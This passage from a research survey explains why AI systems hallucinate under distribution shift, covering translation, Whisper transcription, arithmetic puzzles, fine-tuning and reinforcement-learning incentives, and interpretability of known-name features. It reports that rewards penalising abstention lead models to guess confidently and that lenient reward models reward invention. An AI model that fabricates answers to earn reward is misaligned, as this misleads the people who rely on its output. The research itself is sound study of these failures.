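Suppose such a tree receives the name of an unknown person followed by "was born in". The tests might lead to a leaf that gives each of 100 years a probability of 0.01. A year picked at random from these would almost certainly be wrong, but the finished sentence would read like any other statement of fact. If the leaf instead gave London a probability of 0.4 and every other word a lower one, a program that always chose the most likely word would give London as the birthplace of every unknown person who reached that leaf.

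## Shifted inputs that make systems invent text

A classifier given an unfamiliar picture can at worst pick a wrong label from a fixed list, but a translation system or a speech recogniser produces whole sentences, which can be fluent yet unrelated to its input. Some of the clearest evidence that a changed input can cause this comes from research on machine translation between 2017 and 2021. Those systems are long out of date, but a translation is easy to check against its source, and researchers could compare neural systems with an older kind that failed differently.

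### Translation outside the training domain

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained German-to-English translation systems on five kinds of text, or domains: laws, medical documents, software texts, the Koran and film subtitles. For each domain they built a neural system and a statistical one, which combines stored translations of short phrases. They tested every system on all five domains and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's words and word sequences match a human reference.

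The neural and statistical systems did about equally well on the domain they were trained on. On other domains, the neural system scored lower in 17 of the 20 combinations of training and test domain. For example, when both were trained on medical documents and tested on legal text, the neural system scored 3.9 and the statistical one 10.2.

One of the subtitles was "Schaue um dich herum", which means "Look around you". The statistical system trained on medical text returned "Schaue by dich around", which is useless but visibly broken. The neural system trained on software texts returned "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran returned "Take heed of your own souls". Someone who knows no German could easily take the last of these for a real translation. (Not every neural failure was fluent. The system trained on laws produced "Sughum gravecorn".)

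Neural systems had improved two years later, when Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) repeated the comparison with a transformer in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained both kinds of system on medical text, where the neural system scored 61.5 and the statistical one 58.4. On the other four domains, the neural system averaged 11.7 and the statistical one 11.8.

Equal scores did not mean equal errors, because BLEU gives little credit either to a garbled sentence or to an invented one. One of the researchers therefore rated 100 sentences from each domain without knowing which system had produced them. The ratings covered adequacy, meaning whether the translation conveys what the source says, and fluency, judged without sight of the source. Müller and colleagues counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent:

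| Translation by | Medical text | Average of the other four domains |
|---|---|---|
| Neural system | 2% | 35% |
| Statistical system | 1% | 4% |
| Human (the reference) | 2% | 2% |

Given the 2% for human translations, a few of these verdicts probably reflect poor references or the rater's mistakes, but far too few to explain the 35%. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports similar rates, 1–2% inside the training domain and 33–35% outside it. In one example from Müller and colleagues, a system turned a line telling someone to be subtle into a statement about how a drug behaves in patients with kidney problems, with a reference to section 5.2.

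A statistical translation system must cover every phrase of the source, and it copies any German word it can't translate. A neural system has no such mechanism. Müller and colleagues describe it as a language model of English that receives a numerical representation of the German sentence as an extra input. If that representation is unlike any in training, the rest of the network may make little use of it and still produce fluent English.

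They also tested two simpler explanations. If the other four domains were just harder to translate, a system trained on all five domains should have done badly on them too, but it averaged 35.4 on those four. Unknown words explain only part of the failure. About 20% of the words in the software texts and 18% of those in the subtitles never occurred in the medical training data, yet the neural system scored 17.1 on the software texts and only 3.4 on the subtitles.

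These were hallucinations by any definition, but the shift was large, since film dialogue and medical documents differ in vocabulary, sentence length and style. Koehn and Knowles point out that the right translation of a word can depend on the domain, so this was not purely a covariate shift.

The damage also varied widely between domains. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, trained a system on news and flagged any translation that shared almost no words or word pairs with the reference. They flagged 868 of 2,000 software sentences but only 121 of 2,000 legal ones. Their rule ignores fluency, so it also flags translations that are very bad but not hallucinated.

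To find where the failure began, Yan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the translated words from the network's internal state at each layer. On transcribed talks, it was right 39.0% of the time from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens before any layer processes them. On the flagged sentences alone, it was right 28.6% of the time. After six layers, the figures were 43.4% and 31.5%, so most of the gap was there from the start. The classifier did no worse on the talks as a whole than on news, which suggests that the problem was particular sentences rather than the change of domain itself. But the researchers had selected those sentences because their translations shared almost nothing with the reference, and some may just have had a loose reference or difficult words.

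Neural translation systems could also invent fluent text without a change of domain, when they had little training data or met an unfamiliar word. Koehn and Knowles trained an English–Spanish system on about 0.4 million words, a thousandth of their data, and gave it a headline about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election. It produced Spanish about a coordinating body and the announcement of self-determination. The same design translated the headline well when trained on more data. In another example, a German sentence about police closing in on a man used a verb that never appeared in training. The statistical system left the verb in German, while the neural one translated the sentence to mean that the police had stabbed him.

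### One extra word

In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues looked for much smaller changes with the same effect. They took sentences that a system translated reasonably well, inserted one token into each and translated them again. If the new translation shared almost no words with the old one, they counted it as a hallucination.

*Hallucination*, an online summary of this research, reports that the researchers could make a recurrent network, the standard design of the time, hallucinate on 73% of German test sentences when it always chose the most likely next token. Beam search, which keeps several partial translations and picks the best at the end, lowered the rate to 48%. The rate for a small transformer was about 15%.

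These figures come from a search in which the researchers inserted tokens, including the 100 most common, the 100 rarest and 100 from in between, at the beginning, in the middle and near or at the end of the sentence. If one insertion in a thousand does harm, someone who looks for it can find it, but a user who makes a single typing mistake will seldom trigger it. The 73% is therefore closer to a worst-case figure than to an everyday one. Training on sentences with inserted tokens reduced the rate, but mainly for the types of token and the positions used in training. Kantchelian and colleagues similarly protected boosted trees only against the kind of change they had trained on.

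Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, asked which sentences are vulnerable. They suspected the ones that a system had memorised. To measure memorisation, they trained ten transformers on different random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs. For each pair i they compared the quality M of its translation by the models that had seen it and by those that had not:

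$$\text{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{trained with } i}[M] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{trained without } i}[M].$$

If models score 0.9 on a sentence they have seen and 0.8 when they have not seen it, the value is only 0.1, and they could mostly work out the translation from other examples. If the second score is 0.2, the value is 0.7, and the good translation depends on having seen that sentence.

Raunak and colleagues took 200 sentences from the training data, the 100 most memorised and 100 others chosen at random. They added each of 30 common words, one at a time, to the start of every sentence. At least one of these words triggered a hallucination for 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the random ones. Of the 3,000 insertions in each group, 431 caused hallucinations in the memorised group and one did in the random group.

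The size of this contrast depends on the quality measure. The figures above use character overlap with the reference. With BLEU the counts were 42 and 2, and with exact match they were 8 and 4, so the direction was the same each time. It also agrees with the riddles of Fascendini and colleagues, where the models that reproduced a riddle most closely were the most likely to fail on its altered version. In both cases the system had an answer for one exact input and little that would carry over to similar inputs.

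Adding one common word to the start of a sentence is a small change to the input, and a human translator would either ignore the word or translate it and carry on. An inserted "not" could change the meaning, but it would not justify an unrelated translation. Not every result was clearly a hallucination, because the test only detects a drastic change in the output. The online summary lists four kinds of change: fluent but unrelated text, ungrammatical repetition, text left largely in the source language, and a jump to the end of the sentence. Only the first clearly fits the definition of hallucination used here.

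Raunak and colleagues also produced hallucinations by changing the training data rather than the input. They added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs, about 12% of the total, in several patterns. According to the online summary, this hardly affected the score on ordinary test sentences. But some of the resulting systems hallucinated often on particular source sentences, especially when the added pairs matched many different German sentences with the same few English ones. One system translated a German sentence about the need for more rigorous checks as "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by a remark about the privilege of fighting.

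*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) compares three kinds of small edit to the input of an English–Chinese system. Inserting a random token at the start produced the most hallucinations, 1,307, compared with 623 for misspellings and 270 for capitalising the first letter of some words.

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested much larger systems with the same three edits, including the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. They translated from English into 31 languages and used only sentences that every system handled well before the edit. Average hallucination rates were below 0.3% for every system, even for languages with little training data. For the five languages with the most data, four of the five systems produced no hallucinations, and the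 fifth had a rate of 0.017%.

The fall from 73% to 0.3% overstates the progress, because Agarwal and colleagues searched for a harmful insertion, while Guerreiro and colleagues measured how often simple edits did harm. Still, the newer systems were trained on billions of sentence pairs or vast amounts of web text, which must contain many typing errors. Greater size did not guarantee a lower rate, since in languages with little data the largest of three related models had a higher rate (0.296%) than the middle one (0.083%).

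Scarce training data remained a much bigger problem than typing errors. On unaltered sentences, the multilingual translation models hallucinated well over 10% of the time in some directions, mainly into languages with few examples. ChatGPT's hallucinations were different, mostly text in the wrong language, extra text, or failed attempts to translate. By 2025, language models hallucinated so rarely when translating that researchers had to translate huge amounts of text to collect enough hallucinations for training (*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, 2025). Training on those examples cut the rate by a further 96% on average.

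### Speech recognisers and silence

A speech recogniser often receives stretches of audio without speech, such as pauses, traffic noise or the hum of a computer. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, produces its transcript token by token, as a language model does, and sometimes fills these stretches with words.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings of 437 American speakers through Whisper in the spring of 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In 187 of the recordings, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken, though the rest of the transcript was often highly accurate. One speaker said somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a blood-soaked stroller.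 Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers judged harmful, such as violence, made-up names or illnesses, or an appeal to visit a website.

The researchers found these cases by transcribing every recording twice and comparing the results. When a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", the April transcript added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. Invented text that varies like this fits Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation. The method would miss any invented text that was the same both times, so the true rate may be higher than 1.4%.

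Hallucinations were more common in recordings with a larger share of silence, and long silences are typical of aphasic speech. Recordings from speakers with aphasia averaged 15.5 seconds and 12 words, compared with 7.8 seconds and 16 words for other speakers. But aphasic speech differs from other speech in many ways, so the correlation doesn't show that the pauses caused the hallucinations.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran the missing experiment in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. They took 80 recordings that a newer version, Whisper large-v3, transcribed correctly, and added non-speech sounds before the speech, after it, or both, leaving the speech itself unchanged.

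| Length of each added sound | Transcripts with detected hallucinations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| 1 second | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% |

This is direct evidence that changing an input can turn a correct output into a partly invented one. In a further test with new sounds, filtering out everything except speech before transcription lowered the rate from 21.3% to 0.2%.

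Most of the detected cases were loops, in which Whisper repeats something it has already written. With 30 seconds of added sound, 76% of the affected transcripts contained a loop and 28% contained an entry from a list of commonly invented phrases, so only about 13% of all transcripts contained a listed phrase. A loop has no support in the audio, but it is less likely to mislead a reader than a new sentence. The detector recognised only loops and listed phrases, so it would have missed an original invention like the stroller.

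Barański and colleagues suspect that the rise with length comes partly from the program around the network, which applies extra rules to audio longer than the 30-second pieces Whisper processes. Length also mattered for sounds without speech. When they cut or extended 200 such sounds to a fixed length, Whisper produced text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. The same sound often led to different text at different lengths, so the text was not a mistaken transcription of the sound.

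Whisper produced text for 40.3% of 301,317 clips of noise, silence, animals and machines. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs, and "thanks for watching" a tenth. "Confabulation" fits these phrases less well than the sentences about butter and egg wash, because a phrase that recurs for thousands of unrelated sounds is much less arbitrary.

Ten seconds of background noise can be as long as the speech, which makes it a large change in input space. It is small only in the sense that a person transcribing the recording would think it irrelevant and wait for the speaker to continue.

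Recordings can also differ from familiar ones in ways that make the words harder to hear. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 speech models on many kinds of recording and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify which errors were hallucinations. Some of the results for Whisper large-v3 are below, where word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

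| Recordings | Word error rate | Transcripts with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Audiobooks with noise | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Medical conversations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Court proceedings | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Speech in the home | 32.4% | 15.8% |
| Air traffic control | 65.3% | 17.6% |
| Worst-case noise | 33.3% | 49.8% |

Whisper made about as many errors per word on medical conversations as in court, but hallucinated more than three times as often in court. The word error rate is therefore a poor guide to invention. (For air traffic control it is also inflated, because a recogniser that writes "23" for "two three" loses points.)

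Atwany and colleagues measured each dataset's shift by the distance between a model's average internal activations on that dataset and on the audiobooks. This distance had a correlation of 0.91 with the rise in hallucinations, but ordinary errors rose almost as regularly, so the pattern isn't specific to hallucination. The researchers used the audiobooks as the baseline because most of the models do very well on them. Whisper's training data came from elsewhere, so the distance measures how far a recording is from easy speech, which may differ from how far it is from the training data.

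It is hard to tell a hallucination from a bad mishearing in such recordings. When a speaker said "probably i i had asthma", the model SeamlessM4T transcribed it as "What about Erasmus?" Both GPT-4o mini and a human judge labeled this a hallucination, though "asthma" and "Erasmus" sound rather alike. On a sample of very poor transcripts, two people agreed on the label 71% of the time, and GPT-4o mini's label matched a person's 60% of the time.

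The design of the recogniser seems to matter as well. HuBERT and wav2vec2, which label the sound directly and have no separate component for generating text, hallucinated the least relative to their other errors. On a set of celebrity interviews, HuBERT had a word error rate of 21.3% and hallucinations in 2.4% of transcripts. Qwen2-Audio, which is built around a language model, had a word error rate of 47.4% and hallucinations in 32.1%. This advantage disappeared under worst-case noise, where the judge found hallucinations in all of HuBERT's transcripts. HuBERT's word error rate was then above 100%, so the judge may have been labelling gibberish as hallucination.

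To avoid this ambiguity, researchers increasingly test with audio whose correct transcript is empty. Any text the system produces is then a hallucination, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out. *From Transcription to Reformulation* (2026) extends the idea to real speech played at 3% of its normal amplitude with added noise, which neither people nor machines can understand. A recogniser that never wrote anything would pass all these tests, so *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) pairs them with 29,112 clips in 83 languages in which a synthetic voice actually says the phrases Whisper tends to invent. A system that deletes every "thank you" fails on these clips.

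Better speech recognisers have reduced the problem but not ended it. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), an adapted version of Whisper, produced no harmful hallucinations on the recordings that had caused trouble in Koenecke and colleagues' study, though it fell into loops on ten of them. Newer systems that answer spoken or written questions about audio can be worse. In one example, *HalluAudio* (2026) asked eleven models what the speaker says in a recording with no intelligible speech, and six made up a quotation. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio supplied a sentence about rising tuition costs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reported that a woman had asked about a movie. One small model correctly answered that there was white noise. The case was chosen as an illustration, and the question wrongly implies that there is a speaker, which may have encouraged the models to invent one.

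Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, looked for where in a speech recogniser the transcript can lose its connection to the sound. They studied two networks with noisy audio and with speakers from different backgrounds. Skipping one block of layers in the middle of the encoder, which processes the audio, made little difference, but skipping the last block changed nearly every transcript. Because the experiment disables part of the network on purpose, it shows where the connection can break, and the researchers don't claim that all natural hallucinations begin there.

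### Word problems for language models

A language model answering a question has no source sentence or recording to check the answer against, so researchers look for questions whose right answer is beyond dispute. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) use a puzzle they call the Alice in Wonderland problem. The model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has, and has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister.

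| Alice's brothers | Alice's sisters | Right answer | Answer that leaves out Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Every version has the same structure and is equally easy, so a model that understood one should solve them all. Most of the leading models that Nezhurina et al. tested did much better on some versions than on others. Many scored close to zero on these problems but well on standard benchmarks, perhaps because benchmark questions had leaked into their training data. Control problems of a similar form ruled out simple trouble reading the sentences or the numbers.

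Changing a three to a four may change the right answer, as the edits to the riddles did, but an edit this small shouldn't change how often a model answers correctly. The swings in accuracy are therefore brittleness in the sense used here.

The conventional language models also gave confident, plausible explanations for their wrong solutions. These explanations are hallucinations because they present false steps as fact, whereas a wrong number alone is only an error. Nezhurina et al. compare the explanations to confabulations, but Farquhar and colleagues exclude systematic mistakes from that term, so it would not cover a model that leaves out Alice every time.

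Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, did clearly better, but the accuracy of DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini still varied strongly between equivalent versions of a puzzle. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so we can't infer from their results how often current models fail on such puzzles. More recent models still have the general weakness, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed some of their answers after the barely visible edits by Jung and colleagues.

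Rewording a question without changing its answer gives a cleaner test, because the model only has to repeat its earlier answer. Simhi and colleagues made this kind of edit with their school-project preamble, and by their counts about 17% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's right answers became wrong. This is the closest parallel in language models to the extra word in translation, since adding irrelevant text led the model to give a false answer where it had given a right one. However, the preamble is much longer than one word, and the prompt also changed in at least one other small way.

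*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of adding relevant information to a problem. The researchers wrote 50 templates based on school arithmetic problems. In one, Billy sells DVDs to eight customers, and the first three buy one each. The researchers then added one to six clauses about how many DVDs the next customers bought. All ten open models tested, including some trained specially for mathematics, became less accurate as the number of clauses grew. They often left a term out of the final sum or counted one twice.

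These are arithmetic errors more than inventions, and the shift is small only in style. Each clause adds a step, so we should expect some loss of accuracy. Suppose a model handles each term correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. It will get 94% of three-term sums right but only 83% of nine-term sums, even though its accuracy on each term is the same. A fall in accuracy shows brittleness only if it is steeper than the added steps alone would produce.

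Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence from much smaller networks, which they trained from scratch to sort four numbers. On ordinary test lists the error rate was 1.7%. The characteristic mistake was to mix digits from two of the numbers, so that 6589 and 6682 might come out as 6582 and 6689. The researchers then built lists in which two numbers were close together and comparing their digits gave conflicting answers about which was larger. In this pair, for example, 6589 has the smaller hundreds digit but the larger units digit. The networks mixed digits in 6.6% of such lists, compared with 3.6% when the same number was larger in both digits.

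Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the networks having learned the comparisons of different digits at the same time, instead of learning to use a later digit only when the earlier ones are equal. The comparisons could therefore interfere with one another. The omitted and repeated terms in the DVD problems resemble these mistakes, but the researchers don't claim that large models fail for the same reason.

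In the sorting task, the input and output are both short enough to check completely. The number 6582 has the right length and looks like any other entry, but it was not in the list. It counts as a hallucination by the standard researchers apply to summaries. The network that produced it had about ten million weights and was not trained on sentences.

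## What language models say when a question is unfamiliar

A language model can predict most of the words in a biography without any information about the person. A year or a place follows "She was born in", and biographies usually cover birth, then school, then career. The model can predict these patterns from the preceding text and from what it learned about English from millions of other pages. Only a few tokens, such as the year, depend on who the person is. If the name doesn't activate any useful information in the network, the model gets those tokens wrong, but the rest of the text is as fluent as ever. The translation systems that invented fluent English failed in much the same way.

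Suppose a model has to continue "She was born in" with a year, once for a famous woman and once for a woman who appears nowhere in its training data, and that it gives these probabilities:

| Next word | Famous woman | Unknown woman |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Each of 49 other years | 0.0008 | 0.02 |

The program picks one year in both cases. For the famous woman, it is nearly always 1947. For the unknown woman, it could be 1931 or 1968, and it will be right about one time in 50. As with the decision tree that had to complete "was born in", the printed sentence doesn't show that the year had a low probability, and the words after it are again easy to predict. Many models write a year as two tokens. In those models the "19" is also nearly certain, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the last two digits.

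Once a model has written "She was born in", "I don't know" is no longer a natural continuation. Whether the model declines to answer from the start depends largely on the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

### The best answer that ignores the question

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining uses a vast amount of general text, and fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples, often questions with good answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what fine-tuning teaches a model about questions that it can't answer from pretraining, which they call unfamiliar. (Katie Kang also led the earlier work on classifiers that drift towards a constant output, and the two hypotheses are related.)

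When a fine-tuning question is familiar, the pretrained network already links it to the right answer, and training only has to strengthen the link. An unfamiliar question offers no such link. The network can still lower its training loss, though, by learning what sort of response these questions tend to have. The best it can do without using the question is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i),$$

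where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for question $x_i$, and P is one distribution over responses that has to serve for all of them. The formula differs from the optimal constant solution only in that the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples instead of all of them. The hypothesis is that a model learns this blind guess during fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

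Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with answers A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model, after seeing a few worked examples, gave the right letter a probability below about 0.70. Half of the fine-tuning questions were familiar and half were not. In one version of the data, the right answers to both kinds of question were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C.

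With the B-and-C data, the best blind guess for an unfamiliar question gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each. Its average loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, compared with 1.39 for a guess spread evenly over four letters. The model's behaviour matched the formula. It favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, but as the questions became less familiar, its probabilities for B and C each approached 50%, whichever letter was right. The model trained on evenly spread answers approached 25% for each of the four letters.

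The mix of letters in the whole fine-tuning set can't explain this. Half of the examples were familiar, and their answers were evenly spread across the four letters, so B and C each made up 37.5% of all the answers, and A and D 12.5% each. A model that fell back on the overall mix would have matched those percentages.

Kang and colleagues then turned to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that call for an answer of a few words. Here a question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got it wrong in more than six of twelve attempts. They fine-tuned three models that differed only in the labels:

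| Labels in the fine-tuning data | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The right answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the right answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same share of "I don't know", but not tied to familiarity | No change in how often it wrote "I don't know" |

The last row is the control. That model was trained on "I don't know" just as often as the model in the row above, but it did not learn when to say it. The training data must pair "I don't know" with the questions that this particular model can't answer. Ordinary fine-tuning data pair those questions with answers instead. If people or a larger model write a full and correct reply to every question, a small model will have no way of deriving many of the replies, and it will learn to respond to an obscure name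 with a detailed biography.

Abstaining also loses some correct answers. Under the rule for TriviaQA, the label "I don't know" replaced the right answer to some questions that the model could have answered correctly five times out of twelve. The rule also measures how often the model fails, not how far a question is from its training data, so a hard question about a common subject would count as unfamiliar. The experiments therefore concern questions that a model can't answer, whether because of distribution shift or for some other reason.

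### When guessing pays

Many developers follow this kind of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. The blind guess is now whatever earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A guess that is right with probability p therefore earns on average

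$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3.$$

In one scheme, abstaining also cost 3 points, and in the other it cost nothing.

| Reply to an unfamiliar question | Abstaining costs 3 | Abstaining costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among four letters (p = 0.25) | −1.75 | −1.75 |
| Wild guess at a trivia answer (p = 0.01) | −2.95 | −2.95 |
| Abstain | −3 | 0 |

If abstaining is penalized as much as a mistake, even a wild guess has a slightly higher expected reward. If abstaining carries no penalty, guessing is better only when the guess has more than a 60% chance of being right. The models followed these incentives on both sets of questions. As the questions became less familiar, the models trained with the abstention penalty guessed more often, while those trained without it abstained more often. Before the reinforcement learning began, all of the models had already learned to abstain on about half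 of the exam questions and 40% of the trivia questions, so the ones that guessed already had a way to say they didn't know.

Long answers are harder to grade because somebody has to check every claim. Developers therefore train another network, a reward model, to predict the grade, but its inputs can be unfamiliar too. Kang and colleagues found that reward models also make blind guesses. A reward model rated unfamiliar answers as correct if all the unfamiliar answers in its training data were correct, and as wrong if they were all wrong. Overrating does more harm than underrating because it rewards the language model for making things up.

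They built a more cautious reward model by training it on answers that Llama 2 7B had written itself. On subjects that were unfamiliar to that model, most of its answers were wrong and had low grades, so the reward model learned to give low grades when it couldn't judge. An ordinary reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5, which knew many things that Llama 2 7B did not. The share of true statements in the finished models' writing was as follows:

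| Training | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference texts only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

A model can raise the share of its statements that are true by writing less, but the model trained by reinforcement learning with a cautious reward model made at least as many true statements as the one that had only been fine-tuned, and mostly dropped false ones. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the model without reinforcement learning described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The cautiously trained model wrote that it is a series of short films with puppets, and only the "short films" part was marked as false.

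### Features that respond to known names

A model can only reserve "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions if something inside the network differs between familiar and unfamiliar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a difference in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and again in Llama 3.1 8B. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations x at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

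$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b.$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength. On any given input, most features have a strength of zero. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. Some features, mostly in the middle layers, responded almost entirely to one group across all four kinds of name. One feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", a famous athlete's name with one extra letter, as well as to "20 Angry Men" and a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

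The features also affect what the model writes. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names, and it declined to answer some of them. When they added the unknown-name direction to the activations, it declined nearly all of them, and it even declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made refusals only slightly less common, though in one case it led the model to invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. These additions were about twice as large as the activations, so they don't show how strongly the features act in normal use. The researchers got a better indication by altering the weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name direction, which made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

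The autoencoders learned these features from the pretrained model, before it was fine-tuned for chat. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have linked abstention to a distinction the network already made. This fits the TriviaQA control of Kang and colleagues, since a label is easier to learn when it follows an existing distinction than when it is assigned at random.

Ferrando and colleagues also found how an unknown name loses influence on the answer. In a transformer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and certain heads retrieve facts from the last token of a name. These heads gave less weight to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name direction lowered the weight even for a famous name, and adding the known-name direction raised it. With less information from the name, the next token depends more on the rest of the sentence.

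In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and fairly small model from Anthropic, refusal appears to be the default. A group of "can't answer" features is active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, and features for familiar names switch them off. Without the conversation format, the model continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asks the same thing in a conversation, the model's reply is an apology and a statement that it can find no record of him. Artificially strengthening the features for known answers makes it name a sport more or less at random.

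This arrangement can fail because a familiar name is only a rough sign that the model can supply the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the features for known names were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. It declined without this intervention when the question was about a less famous researcher. These features are only part of the mechanism, because strengthening the ones for unknown names did not make Haiku decline to say which sport Michael Jordan plays.

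### When little of the input gets through

An unknown name still carries some information, such as a likely sex or nationality. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) removed even that by giving 1.3 million images of pure random noise to a version of CLIP, a vision model that learns to match pictures with captions. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations, then used 50,000 ordinary photographs to check what the resulting features responded to. They counted a feature as meaningful if the 16 photographs that activated it most had closely related labels. Many features passed, although the autoencoders had been trained only on activations from noise. Some features could also change the model's output. When the researchers added one feature's direction to the activations while the model processed 32 unrelated pictures, the model labelled all of them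 with that feature's category.

Suresh and colleagues also scrambled real inputs to varying degrees. Shuffling small patches of a picture activated up to 38 more features than the intact picture did, and shuffling individual words in a text activated up to 81 more in Pythia-160m, a very small language model. Shuffling larger pieces had less effect, and the increase was greatest in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that transformers impose familiar structure on inputs that have none.

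Part of this may be because those autoencoders learned to describe the activations of ordinary pictures and text with few features, and needed more to describe unfamiliar kinds of activations. The finding doesn't contradict the shrinking signals in unfamiliar images, because more features can be active even when the overall signal is weaker.

Suresh and colleagues studied hallucination more directly, using Gemma 2B's summaries of 1,006 articles. They could predict whether a summary would be more or less faithful than the median from the features that the article activated before the model wrote anything. These predictions were right 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. When they predicted each summary's score instead, the predictions explained about 27% of the variation. They then switched off the ten features most closely tied to hallucination, and the average hallucination score in the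 worst quarter of the summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that fall may have little to do with the choice of features, since almost any change will tend to improve results picked for being the worst.

Models that describe pictures can be tested more directly, because researchers can vary how much information from the picture reaches the text. In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the picture, the text or both with noise and measured how much each attention head's output changed. In captions from two 7B models, the picture accounted for about 44% of the information in heads that depended on both picture and text when the model wrote a correct token, and about 31% when it wrote a hallucinated one.

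They then changed the balance while the model was writing. To give the picture a share α in a head where its share is $\alpha_{\text{vis}}$, they multiplied the visual part by $\alpha/\alpha_{\text{vis}}$ and the language part by $(1-\alpha)/(1-\alpha_{\text{vis}})$. For example, raising the picture's share from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies the visual part by 1.67 and the language part by 0.71. For LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, the table gives a general quality score and the share of captions that mention an object not in the picture.

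| Share given to the picture | Captions with invented objects, LLaVA | Captions with invented objects, Qwen | Quality, LLaVA | Quality, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 51.0% | 27.2% | 72.5 | 76.8 |
| 0.3 | 39.0% | 23.8% | 72.1 | 75.6 |
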